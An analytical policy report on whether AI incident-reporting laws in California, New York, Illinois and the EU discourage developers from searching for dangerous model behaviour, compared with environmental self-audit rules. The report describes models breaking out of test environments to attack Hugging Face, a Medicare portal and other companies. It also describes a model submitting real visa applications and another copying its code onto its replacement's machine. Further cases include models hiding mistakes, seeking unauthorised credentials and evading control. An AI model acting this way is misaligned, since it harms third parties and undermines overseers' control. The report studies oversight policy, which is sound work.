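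But the New York and Illinois test covers only what a developer should have concluded from facts it had already learned. Nothing in the wording suggests that a developer "learns" what is in a file nobody has opened, such as Anthropic's logs before the July search. A constructive knowledge rule would also cover facts the developer should have found.

The three laws also require little investigation after the first report. A developer that later discovers more "may" file an amended report. A developer that files an accurate first report and then stops investigating doesn't seem to breach the reporting duty.

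Members of the public can also report incidents to the state agencies, so others may look for problems even if the developer doesn't. The agencies must review developers' reports, and they "may" review reports from the public.

### Deception during an evaluation

The fourth category is the only one that does not require harm. It is also the one a developer is most likely to find only by looking for it, because when a model successfully deceives its developer, there is no injured outsider to report it.

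SB 53 doesn't count deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" as an incident, probably because researchers stage such behaviour in order to study it, though the bill's findings don't give a reason. The Assembly committee's analysis describes an experiment in which a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version. If every result of this kind were an incident, a developer that ran a hundred such experiments could have dozens of reports to file and a worse record than a developer that ran none. The agency would also receive many reports of behaviour that testers had deliberately elicited.

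Under the exclusion, a developer that deliberately gets its model to deceive it in an experiment does not have to file the incident report otherwise due within 15 days or 72 hours. The developer may still have to summarise the result before release or in its quarterly submission, because those duties have no similar exception.

The protection is doubtful for other kinds of testing. Arnold and Llerena think OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face arguably fell outside the exclusion, because it began in an evaluation of hacking ability that wasn't designed to elicit deception. On their reading, a deceptive act that is exempt in a deception test could be reportable in a cybersecurity test. A cautious lawyer might advise stating in every test plan that the test is also meant to elicit deception, though it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

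The incident rules give no protection to reviews of real use. A developer that searches the records of its own staff's work with a model is looking for behaviour outside any evaluation, which is arguably the best evidence of how the model acts when nobody has set up a test to tempt it. If fear of reporting discourages developers from looking anywhere under these rules, it should do so here.

The remaining condition, that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", makes a report less likely. Arnold and Llerena think it would be the hardest part to satisfy in the Hugging Face case. They also point out that the requirement is circular, because often nobody can tell whether an event shows deception or increased risk without the further information that incident reports are supposed to produce. This helps a developer that is reluctant to report, since an engineer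 who thoroughly investigates an odd transcript may establish that it was a reportable incident, while one who only glances at it may never have enough facts for a reasonable belief.

### Reports that depend on an assessment

Risk assessments provide most of what the state laws could reveal about a dangerous model before anyone is hurt. Arnold and Llerena, writing about models that a company uses internally but hasn't released, warn that the company gains by skimping on an assessment if the law sets no minimum for it.

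The wording of the internal-use duty closely fits this warning. The duty covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk but doesn't require one, so a developer that made none during the quarter would apparently have nothing to summarise.

The same laws complicate the argument by also requiring large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Developers can be fined for not following it. If the framework promises a biological test before every major release, the developer has to run that test.

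How much this helps depends on what the developer promised. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for the disclosures, and Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* criticises the law for not defining an adequate assessment or requiring specific testing protocols. A framework that promises "appropriate evaluations" commits the company to very little. New York requires developers to describe their approach "in detail", which may produce firmer commitments. A developer can also weaken its framework later, though it must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it.

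Arnold and Llerena's argument is therefore stronger for cursory assessments than for missing ones. A large developer that never assessed internal risk would probably violate its own framework, but one that spent two days on the assessment instead of two weeks probably wouldn't, unless the framework was unusually specific.

Developers must publish summaries of the pre-release assessments they conducted "pursuant to" their frameworks, along with the results. This requirement may not cover exploratory tests outside the framework. That leaves researchers some room to investigate without publishing, which should make developers less reluctant to look for dangerous findings, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks short.

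The duty to publish arises when the developer releases a new or substantially modified model. If the hypothetical developer ran its two-week test, got a bad result and abandoned the release, it would have no release summary to publish. It would have to tell the state only if the test formed part of an assessment of internal use. If it added safeguards and released the model, it would have to summarise its assessments, but the word "summaries" leaves it considerable freedom in describing a problem it had already fixed. This is close to the economic model's favourable case, in which a firm can avoid the penalty by dropping or repairing the product.

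Illinois will require independent safety audits of frontier models from 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the law, SB 315, as the first state law to require such audits. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, can't have a financial interest in the developer, and must describe material deviations from the law's requirements. The developer then has to publish the report with redactions. An auditor should be able to detect that a developer skipped a test it had promised, but the audit concerns compliance, so the auditor doesn't have to assess whether the developer promised the right tests.

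Arnold and Llerena propose several changes that would give developers less reason to avoid looking for dangerous findings. One is to set minimum requirements for assessments. They also favour periodic reports over reports tied to a release, citing the argument by METR and similar organisations that release deadlines encourage rushed assessments. Finally, they suggest letting companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that a company isn't worse off for having found a problem.

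From January 2027, California's agency must publish information about incidents only in anonymised and aggregated form. Readers may still be able to guess which company had an incident, because there are perhaps only five or six possibilities.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what an internal-use summary should contain. They suggest including, among other items, how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and scores on a few standard benchmarks for every major internal update or every 90 days. A rule requiring those scores would in effect require testing, since a developer can't report a score without running the benchmark. Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential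 reporting can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads.

### The ban on misleading statements

All three state laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable under the circumstances.

One commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an online summary by the user tlevin, argued that this ban gives AI companies an incentive to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another pointed to the good-faith exception and guessed that bad faith would be hard to prove in court. The first commenter replied that saying nothing is probably still safer, especially for a company whose honest view differs from the prevailing one.

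The summary's writer replied that this would be a problem if the ban stood alone, but that the same law requires developers to publish their frameworks and summarise their assessments of specific models, so they can't avoid the subject. The critic accepted that these requirements limit the effect in those documents, but maintained that the incentive remains elsewhere, such as in podcasts and blog posts, where nobody is obliged to speak.

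Both points seem right, and they concern different kinds of speech. The required documents probably matter more to a regulator, but losing informal remarks would still be a real drawback, because an executive's offhand comment in an interview can reveal a worry that a carefully reviewed summary leaves out.

The dispute is about what companies will say, but the ban could also affect how thoroughly they test. A developer that has run the biological test and seen a bad result can't claim that its model is safe. One that ran only the written questions might honestly believe its model is safe and say so, so in this respect the ban puts developers that know more at a disadvantage. The reasonableness requirement has the opposite effect. If the developer's own staff consider written questions a poor guide, a confident assurance based on them may not be reasonable, and the developer has to test further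 or make a weaker claim.

A company can usually make a weaker claim. For example, "We found no significant help with biological weapons using written questions" would be true, and probably lawful if the company didn't present it as proof of more. Whether the ban leads to more testing therefore depends on whether customers and regulators accept such claims.

### Compulsory tests in Europe

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine violations since August 2026. The Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, describes the duties in more detail.

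The duty to report serious incidents, also in Article 55, still depends on what the developer knows. The Code's deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. European developers therefore face much the same incentive as American ones when deciding whether to review old logs.

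### Which duties could deter a search

A legal requirement to run a test can't deter a developer from running it, though it may affect how thoroughly the developer does so. A duty to report only incidents that involve death or injury should also have little effect on testing before release, because no evaluation result can trigger it. Its likely drawback is that a developer may be slow to check whether its model contributed to a harm that others have already noticed.

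The argument that a reporting duty covers only what a developer knows applies most strongly to the confidential quarterly summaries of internal risk, because their content depends almost entirely on what the developer chooses to assess. Summaries published at release could embarrass a company more, but the developer's own framework limits how much it can leave out of them.

The duty to report deception outside evaluations has the fewest of these safeguards. No state law requires a developer to search its records for such behaviour, but a developer that searches and finds some has at most 15 days to report it in California and will have three days in New York and Illinois.

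## What AI developers gained and lost by disclosing

A duty to disclose deters a developer from running a test only if disclosing bad news would harm the developer and that harm would outweigh its own reasons to run it. Several developers disclosed bad news in 2026, which gives some evidence on both points. Most of the cases involved models that reached real computer systems during testing or training.

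Few of these disclosures were clearly compulsory. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) concludes that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report such breakouts, and that none so far has clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53. No US state law ordered the developers to search their records, either. The cases are therefore better evidence of how governments, the press and victims treat a developer that discloses than of how developers behave under a strict duty.

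### Who found the problems, and how long disclosure took

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned the developer's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face found the breach; OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July | 21 July, from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI model enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 23 September, from the prime minister |
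| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies | May | The outside tester alerted developers in late July | 18 September, after a newspaper asked |
| An Anthropic model submits 20 visa applications | May and August | Anthropic | 9 October, from Anthropic |

Hugging Face went to the local police before it knew who had attacked it, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later the two companies compared notes and realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI's technical report adds that Hugging Face had already found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI probably couldn't have hidden its role for long, so it lost little by going public on 21 July.

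*The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) criticises OpenAI for missing earlier chances to act. In late May an internal team saw a model using the internet when it shouldn't have. In late June on-call staff traced an alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test could continue. After another alert in early July, OpenAI took the affected system offline but resumed testing on 7 July, a day before models reached the internet again. These missed chances don't look like the result of OpenAI being discouraged from seeking dangerous findings, since it had paid for the monitoring and received the alerts. By its own account, the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp what the alerts meant.

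In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an internal model, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The model got into the portal and retrieved non-public data, although OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI found the breach through a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Four weeks later it emailed the agency responsible, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

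The public learned of the breach 96 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find it and at least 29 more to tell the agency, and the prime minister announced it 13 days later. A 72-hour deadline like New York's could have cut about 26 days from the time OpenAI took to tell the agency, but it would not have helped the company find the breach sooner.

The Gemini incidents took place in a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests models for several developers. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that the incidents had the same causes as those involving other developers' models, and that Irregular notified the "relevant labs" in late July. On 27 July, Anthropic had told Irregular about three incidents of its own, so Anthropic's log review may have led to Google learning about the Gemini incidents. Google contacted the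 three affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests, but said nothing publicly for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

The visa applications came from a test in which Anthropic's model had to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. Hoefer (2026) writes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the department processed none of the 20 incomplete applications. Anthropic notified the agencies involved in this and similar cases, briefed the White House, and published an account that named no organisations.

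### What the disclosures cost

OpenAI suffered the heaviest consequences, but the break-ins would have caused many of them no matter how the incidents became known. The company stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was keeping a larger training run on hold. The newsletter thezvi quotes Altman as saying OpenAI had also moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring.

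If a dangerous finding is secret, the developer can continue training, but this is harder to defend once the public knows. A disclosure mandate can therefore make a bad result more damaging to the developer by making it harder to ignore. A developer that would feel bound to pause anyway has a reason to avoid the test even without a mandate, because pausing would set it back whether or not it disclosed the finding.

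OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation into the incident. LawAI considers the attack reportable under the EU act, but Fischer and Presta think the question is open because the attack injured nobody and didn't disrupt critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance isn't binding.

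Other developers could learn from this inquiry to investigate more thoroughly before they report, or to report nothing unless the law plainly requires it. Staying silent wouldn't have helped OpenAI much, since Hugging Face had already announced the breach. A developer that found an incident nobody else had noticed would be more tempted to stay silent, because its own report would prompt the inquiry.

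Legal liability has so far added little to what developers lose by disclosing, at least in the United States. According to Fischer and Presta, companies mostly bear no responsibility when their models break into other systems. The main computer-fraud statute requires proof of intent, and most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data. But Hoefer points out that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which would help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Such a report would therefore add more to a developer's legal risk under a liability bill that made damages depend on what the developer knew than under one that imposed strict liability.

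The political consequences have been more visible. The Medicare breach led to an Australian government taskforce and a rapid review, and strengthened the government's case for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI apologised in September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then flew to Sydney and apologised again to a parliamentary committee. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, presents Sam Altman's absence as a way to limit publicity.

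A new law prompted by one company's disclosure would also bind competitors that had disclosed nothing, so the company wouldn't necessarily be at a disadvantage. Its competitors would still have reason to wish it hadn't disclosed. If developers care about their standing with one another, this shared burden could discourage disclosure, an effect that counting fines wouldn't measure.

*Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) describes a securities filing in which Anthropic warns investors that the government might retaliate for the company's public statements on AI regulation and safety, including through investigations and action against employees' visas. Companies list many risks in such filings that never materialise, and this risk concerns policy positions more than incident reports. Still, the filing suggests that a developer may worry about how officials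 will react to unwelcome statements about safety.

### What the developers gained

Prompt cooperation earned OpenAI some goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's collaboration. Even in the Medicare case, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called OpenAI very constructive and open in its dealings with the government since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). But Albanese had little reason to antagonise a company whose help the government still needed, so such remarks probably overstate how well the disclosure went.

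A developer that has searched can also give a reassuring answer. *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that, at the hearing where Kwon apologised, Anthropic said a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems. A company that had never searched could not honestly have said so. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, firms get this kind of benefit from a good test result when buyers worry about the product. The Australian hearing suggests that firms can also get it when governments are worried.

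Disclosure may also do a company less harm as more companies do it. In September OpenAI published six further incidents, the earliest from the previous October, in which models concealed mistakes, sought credentials they weren't authorised to use or uploaded files to public sites. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, quote Kai Chen, a research lead at the company, describing the step as voluntary. Two days later, when Google confirmed the Gemini incidents, Sabin noted that Google had been one of the few AI labs not to have disclosed a breach of this kind. By then, if a developer reported no incidents, people may have been less likely to think it was safe than to suspect it hadn't looked for them or was withholding them.

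### Criticism for finding and reporting late

Much of the anger in these cases was about delay. In its apology to Australia, OpenAI conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Developers can avoid that criticism by reporting as soon as they find something, so it shouldn't do much to discourage them from seeking dangerous findings.

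Anthropic also disclosed in October that a model had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company discovered this in late September and told the police in early October. The police objected to the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the tip, most of which had passed before Anthropic knew about it. Criticism of late detection gives developers a reason to monitor their models continuously, but it could also discourage them from searching old records, because the delay looks worse the older the incident is.

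The White House's reaction to Anthropic's October disclosures could either encourage or discourage developers from looking for dangerous findings. Its new task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. At its first formal meeting, a few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

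These practices cover "control incidents", in which a model takes significant actions that nobody asked for and compromises its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company is affected. They also invite reports of near misses. Often only the developer could discover such an event, as with the deception that states require developers to report, so making these reports compulsory could discourage developers from looking. The federal practices partly counter this because they call for developers to keep tamper-resistant logs and reconstruct what their models did. But the practices are voluntary, and the White House demand for immediate disclosure doesn't seem to rest on a clear statutory duty.

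### When a dangerous finding attracts customers

In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at hacking than its predecessors, and restricted access to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software. A review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found that the ability to exploit software flaws had made a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

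Announcing that a model can find weaknesses in software can help a company sell its products. Businesses want to find those weaknesses before an attacker does, and investors may take the result as a sign of technical leadership. If customers value a capability, the developer has a commercial reason to test for it with strong elicitation and publish the result, whether or not a law requires this, and may even be tempted to exaggerate.

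The announcement also prompted calls for the government to vet powerful models before release. A developer that expects vetting to delay its products has some reason to understate what its model can do. For hacking ability, this reason conflicts with the commercial benefit of publicity, which seems to have mattered more in April.

The hypothetical biological test would do much less to help a developer sell its model. Few legitimate customers would pay more for a model because it could help someone carry out a biological attack, although some might value the scientific skills behind that ability. Finding control failures would help sales even less, because a model that acts without permission is a worse product for nearly every customer. Anthropic's willingness to publicise Mythos's hacking ability is therefore weak evidence that developers will search for biological hazards or disobedience.

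### Reasons to look regardless

A developer deciding whether to search its old logs can compare the costs of finding an incident itself with the risk that somebody else will expose it. Let p be the chance that the logs contain an unknown incident, r the value of being able to repair the cause, and s the cost of disclosing it. If the developer doesn't search, an outsider exposes the incident with probability q, which costs the developer o. If the search costs k, reliably finds the incident and prevents the cost of exposure by an outsider, it is worthwhile when:

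p(r + qo − s) > k

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of an incident is one in two, repair is worth $10 million, disclosure costs $20 million, exposure by an outsider costs $60 million and the search costs $1 million. The developer should then search if the chance of exposure is above 20%. If a stricter mandate doubles the cost of disclosure to $40 million, the threshold rises to about 53%. If disclosure still costs $20 million but exposure by an outsider costs $120 million, the threshold falls to 10%. A regulator can therefore encourage search by treating companies much better if they come forward than if outsiders expose them.

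How likely a finding is to be exposed depends on its type. Hugging Face noticed its attacker, but Australia learned of the Medicare breach only from an email OpenAI sent 83 days after the breach. Outside testers and journalists can also expose an incident, as a newspaper did in the Gemini case. A biological capability has no victim until someone uses it, so before an attack only outside testers are likely to expose it.

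Developers benefited substantially in these cases from being able to fix the problems they found. After its July findings, Anthropic built an automated system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also added tests to its pre-release checks, because its existing audits hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. In a simulation based on one of the incidents, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, the model involved, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. That difference can't be credited to the findings, since Anthropic tentatively attributes the improvement in reasoning to training changes. But the findings let the company measure a problem it would otherwise have underestimated.

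Developers also have reason to look for dangerous behavior to protect their own systems, even if customers are indifferent and victims never sue. The models that attacked Hugging Face had already interfered with OpenAI's research systems, and in early July their activity disabled one internal service. OpenAI discovered what had happened after an alert about its own network. Protecting its own systems gives a developer reason to look for models that evade control, but much less reason to look for models that might give a user dangerous help with biology.

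Customers' reactions are harder to observe. OpenAI stressed in its report that the Hugging Face incident had not affected customer data or its products, presumably to reassure worried businesses. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in late October, less than three weeks after it disclosed the visa applications. Its disclosures evidently hadn't stopped it from approaching investors, but nobody can tell how they affected the company's value.

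Insurers could give developers another reason to search for dangerous findings. Hoefer argues that a collection of incident reports would help insurers work out which controls reduce risk. Insurers could then charge less to developers with good monitoring. But they could also raise premiums for developers that report incidents, which would discourage developers from searching.

Staff also make some of the decisions about what to investigate. Under the procedure that OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag a suspected incident for review, and employees who favour disclosing an incident can appeal to senior leaders if overruled. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, with longer for complex cases that involve other organisations. OpenAI has in effect adopted a disclosure mandate for itself, although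 it decides which cases qualify and can change the rules. This suggests that the company thinks the benefits of disclosure sometimes outweigh the drawbacks.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Disclosure can also hurt the researchers who look for dangers. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press covered the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

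The researchers reject that account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator that had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

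The public accounts don't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict sensitive information, such as unpatched security flaws, but it can also use such restrictions to silence inconvenient employees. How hard other staff look for dangerous findings may depend more on what they believe happened than on which account is correct. If they conclude that talking frankly with an outside evaluator could get them fired, they may share less, or avoid work that produces findings they would feel obliged to share. This could happen even if the dismissals were justified, unless the company makes clear what its employees may disclose.

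The case also shows a limit of the economic models, which treat a developer as a single decision-maker. A disclosure might help the company's reputation but harm the researcher who pushed for it, or embarrass the company while improving the researcher's standing among colleagues elsewhere. The right to appeal that OpenAI introduced in September is useful only if employees think they can use it safely.

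### Tests that never happened

No developer seems to have published a measurement of its search effort before and after SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The available figures, such as those for Anthropic's two log reviews and OpenAI's review of billions of runs, describe individual searches after the Hugging Face attack. According to a Bot Mutiny headline, OpenAI's review of its models' activity cost more than $500,000 a day. At that rate, two days of searching cost as much as California's largest fine for a single violation, so the expense of a search on this scale may be a greater deterrent than the fine.

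These figures suggest that developers searched harder in the second half of 2026, while California's disclosure mandate, SB 53, was in force. That counts against the idea that any disclosure mandate will stop developers from looking. SB 53 may still have had some deterrent effect, because the Hugging Face attack gave every developer a strong new reason to search, and their reviews might have been even larger without the law. SB 53 also covered so few incidents that it was a weak test of the theory.

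Even better data would not provide a comparison group, because SB 53 began to apply to all the leading developers on the same day. Comparing developers' searches before and after that date is also difficult, because models were becoming more capable, which gives developers more to test for each year, and automated review was making searches easier. A count of transcripts measures how widely a developer searched but not how carefully.

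The disclosed cases can't fill this gap, because every one of them began with somebody finding something. If three of six developers search their logs, find a break-in and publish it, the other three may be silent because they searched and had nothing to find. They may also have break-ins they haven't discovered because they feared the consequences and didn't search. The public sees three disclosures and three silent companies either way, so it can't tell whether the mandate deterred half the developers or none.

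The disclosed cases may understate how much disclosure hurts developers. Developers that expect disclosure to hurt them badly are the least likely to search for dangerous findings, so they are underrepresented among the companies that disclosed. This may partly explain why some of the companies that came forward in 2026 faced mild consequences.

Incidents that outsiders expose show some of what developers failed to look for, but rarely why. Before July 2026, no one at Anthropic had read the evidence of break-ins in its logs, and OpenAI's staff dealt with several warnings separately. Haste, poor tools, a failure to imagine the problem or a preference for not knowing could each explain this.

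## What happened when environmental self-audits were protected

From 1993 on, some American states gave legal protection to companies that audited their own pollution, while others gave less or none. Researchers could therefore compare companies under different rules, which the AI record does not allow.

An environmental audit is a company's own check on whether it complies with pollution law. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, cite an estimate by Occidental Petroleum that just four of its plants in Texas had 140,000 points to monitor for leaking emissions. With so much to check, a company that doesn't audit itself may not know whether it is breaking the law.

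Companies said that auditing themselves was risky because an audit report, which one commentator called a "prosecutorial road map", lists their violations for anyone who obtains it. Regulators could use it to justify fines, prosecutors to build cases against managers, and citizen groups to sue.

During a costly review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, Coors discovered that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state sought more than $1 million in fines. According to Pfaff and Sanchirico, the state would never have known of the violations without the company's investigation. The case makes it easy to understand why companies might fear auditing themselves, but neither it nor commentators' complaints can show how many audits companies decided not to do.

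### Privilege, immunity and the federal Audit Policy

*Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) lists 24 states that adopted an audit privilege and 22 that adopted penalty immunity; 20 adopted both. Most of these laws covered only civil and administrative cases, though eight states extended some protection to criminal ones.

A typical privilege covered the audit report but not documents the law required the company to keep. The company usually lost the privilege if it failed to correct the violation diligently. The immunity laws generally set looser conditions than the federal government did, with no fixed timetable for disclosure and a narrower duty to cooperate.

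The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued its own Audit Policy in December 1995. It divides a penalty into the money the company saved by breaking the rule and a punitive part that reflects the gravity of the violation. The company always owes the first part. Stafford (2007), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, sets out nine conditions for escaping the whole of the second:

- The company found the violation through an audit or a similar systematic review.
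- No law, permit or settlement required the process that uncovered it.
- The company disclosed it within 21 days of discovery. The limit was 10 days until the EPA revised the policy in 2000.
- The disclosure came before any announced inspection or investigation, or notice of a lawsuit.
- The company repaired any harm and corrected the violation within 60 days, unless technical problems made that impossible.
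- It worked out the cause and took steps to prevent a recurrence.
- The plant had no similar violation in the past three years, and the parent company's other plants had none in the past five.
- The violation caused no serious harm or imminent danger, and didn't breach an existing order or agreement.
- The company cooperated and handed over the documents the EPA asked for.

The EPA cuts the punitive penalty by 75% for a company that meets every condition except the first. It also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that act in good faith, as long as no actual harm has occurred. The 2000 revision made the policy easier for large companies to use. According to FindLaw's *Environmental Law News Bulletin*, it clarified that an investigation at one plant does not necessarily rule out relief for violations the company discovers at its other plants.

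The EPA consistently refused to grant an audit privilege. It expects cooperating companies to provide access to the part of the audit report that revealed the violation and to the people who carried out the audit, and a privilege would obstruct this. Guerrero and Innes describe a wider objection from regulators and environmental groups, that privilege lets companies hide offences and immunity takes away their reason to prevent them.

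The EPA insisted on recovering the savings, which answers part of the second objection. Stafford gives the example of a plant that fails to sample its waste for several months. If the EPA forgave the whole penalty, the plant could skip the sampling on purpose, confess and keep what it saved. The EPA also declined to promise fewer inspections for companies that audit, calling such a commitment "fraught with legal and policy obstacles".

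### Penalties that must encourage both testing and repair

Pfaff and Sanchirico treat self-auditing as two steps, because a company has to look for a problem before it can fix it. Penalties have to give it a reason to do both. But looking creates documents and witnesses that make the regulator more likely to catch any violation the company doesn't fix.

To illustrate their model with numbers, suppose a plant causes $100,000 of harm, and the regulator has a 30% chance of catching it if the company has audited and a 15% chance if it hasn't. To get an audited company to make any repair that costs less than the harm, the regulator must set the expected fine at $100,000, which means an actual fine of about $333,000. A company that hasn't audited faces the same fine but half the chance of detection, so it expects to pay only $50,000.

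If the repair costs $40,000, an audit that leads to it makes society $60,000 better off, before the cost of the audit. The company gains only $10,000, because it spends $40,000 to avoid an expected fine of $50,000. It will therefore refuse to pay $20,000 for the audit, even though society would be $40,000 better off after that cost.

If the repair costs $150,000, it isn't worth making, and the company won't make it whether or not it knows about the problem. But the audit still raises the company's expected fine from $50,000 to $100,000. Companies complained about this effect. Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that companies also undervalue audits that lead to worthwhile repairs.

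A larger fine doesn't solve the problem. If the regulator doubles it to $667,000, an unaudited company expects to pay the full $100,000, but an audited one expects to pay $200,000 and will spend more on repairs than they are worth. A negligence rule, which fines companies only for problems they should have fixed, removes the penalty for finding an unfixable problem, but companies still undervalue the repairs they ought to make.

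Pfaff and Sanchirico's ideal remedy is to set two fines, in this example $333,000 for a company that has audited and $667,000 for one that hasn't. Either company then expects to pay $100,000 for an unrepaired problem, so auditing no longer makes a company worse off. This also addresses the legal scholar Dana's argument that immunity for audited violations weakens the incentive to prevent them. The regulator encourages audits by setting a higher fine for companies that haven't audited, and those that have are still fined for violations.

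A regulator seldom knows how hard a company has looked for problems, so Pfaff and Sanchirico propose three substitutes that the regulator can observe.

The government could set the fine according to how it caught the violation. In the paper's example, 70% of audited companies that get caught are caught with the help of a revealing document, compared with 20% of unaudited ones. The expected fine equals the harm for both groups if the fine is one and a third times the harm when there is such a document and eight times the harm when there isn't. (The paper prints the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the probabilities require one and a third.) Few prosecutors would find it natural that a company with an incriminating memo in its files would pay much less than a company with nothing on paper.

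The regulator could instead reward disclosure. Say a company pays $100,000 if it reports its problem and $667,000 if it is caught without having reported. An audited company that keeps quiet then expects to pay $200,000, so it reports. Pfaff and Sanchirico warn that this works only if reports are truthful. A company might confess to its milder violations, hoping the regulator will leave the worst ones alone, and a company that had never audited might invent a moderate problem for the same reason.

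The last substitute, called inverse negligence, adds a fine when the regulator discovers a problem that the company would have fixed had it known. Like a constructive knowledge rule, it punishes ignorance, whereas criminal law usually punishes a company more for having known. The regulator would need a good idea of what repairs cost.

None of these remedies matches the Audit Policy, which requires the company to both disclose the violation and correct it. A company that finds a violation too expensive to correct gets no relief, which is one of the two cases where a self-audit leaves it worse off.

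### Whether companies audited more

Companies don't have to tell the EPA that they have an audit programme, so researchers have had very little data on auditing itself. Most studies measure disclosures, detected violations or emissions instead.

The most direct evidence comes from *Fostering Regulatory Compliance* (Khanna and Diah, 2011), which used a sample of S&P 500 firms and jointly estimated whether a facility audited and whether it complied with the Clean Air Act. State privilege and immunity laws had no statistically significant effect on auditing. Facilities were more likely to audit if their parent firm had undergone inspections, faced a greater threat of liability for contaminated sites, or was large and therefore visible.

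This result is evidence that legal protection doesn't greatly increase auditing, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. Firms of this size have lawyers and compliance staff, and many would presumably have audited under any law. A small manufacturer might respond differently. The federal policy took effect in every state at once, at the end of 1995, so later comparisons between states mostly measure what a state's privilege or immunity added to it. The federal policy itself has no comparison group, and neither does California's SB 53.

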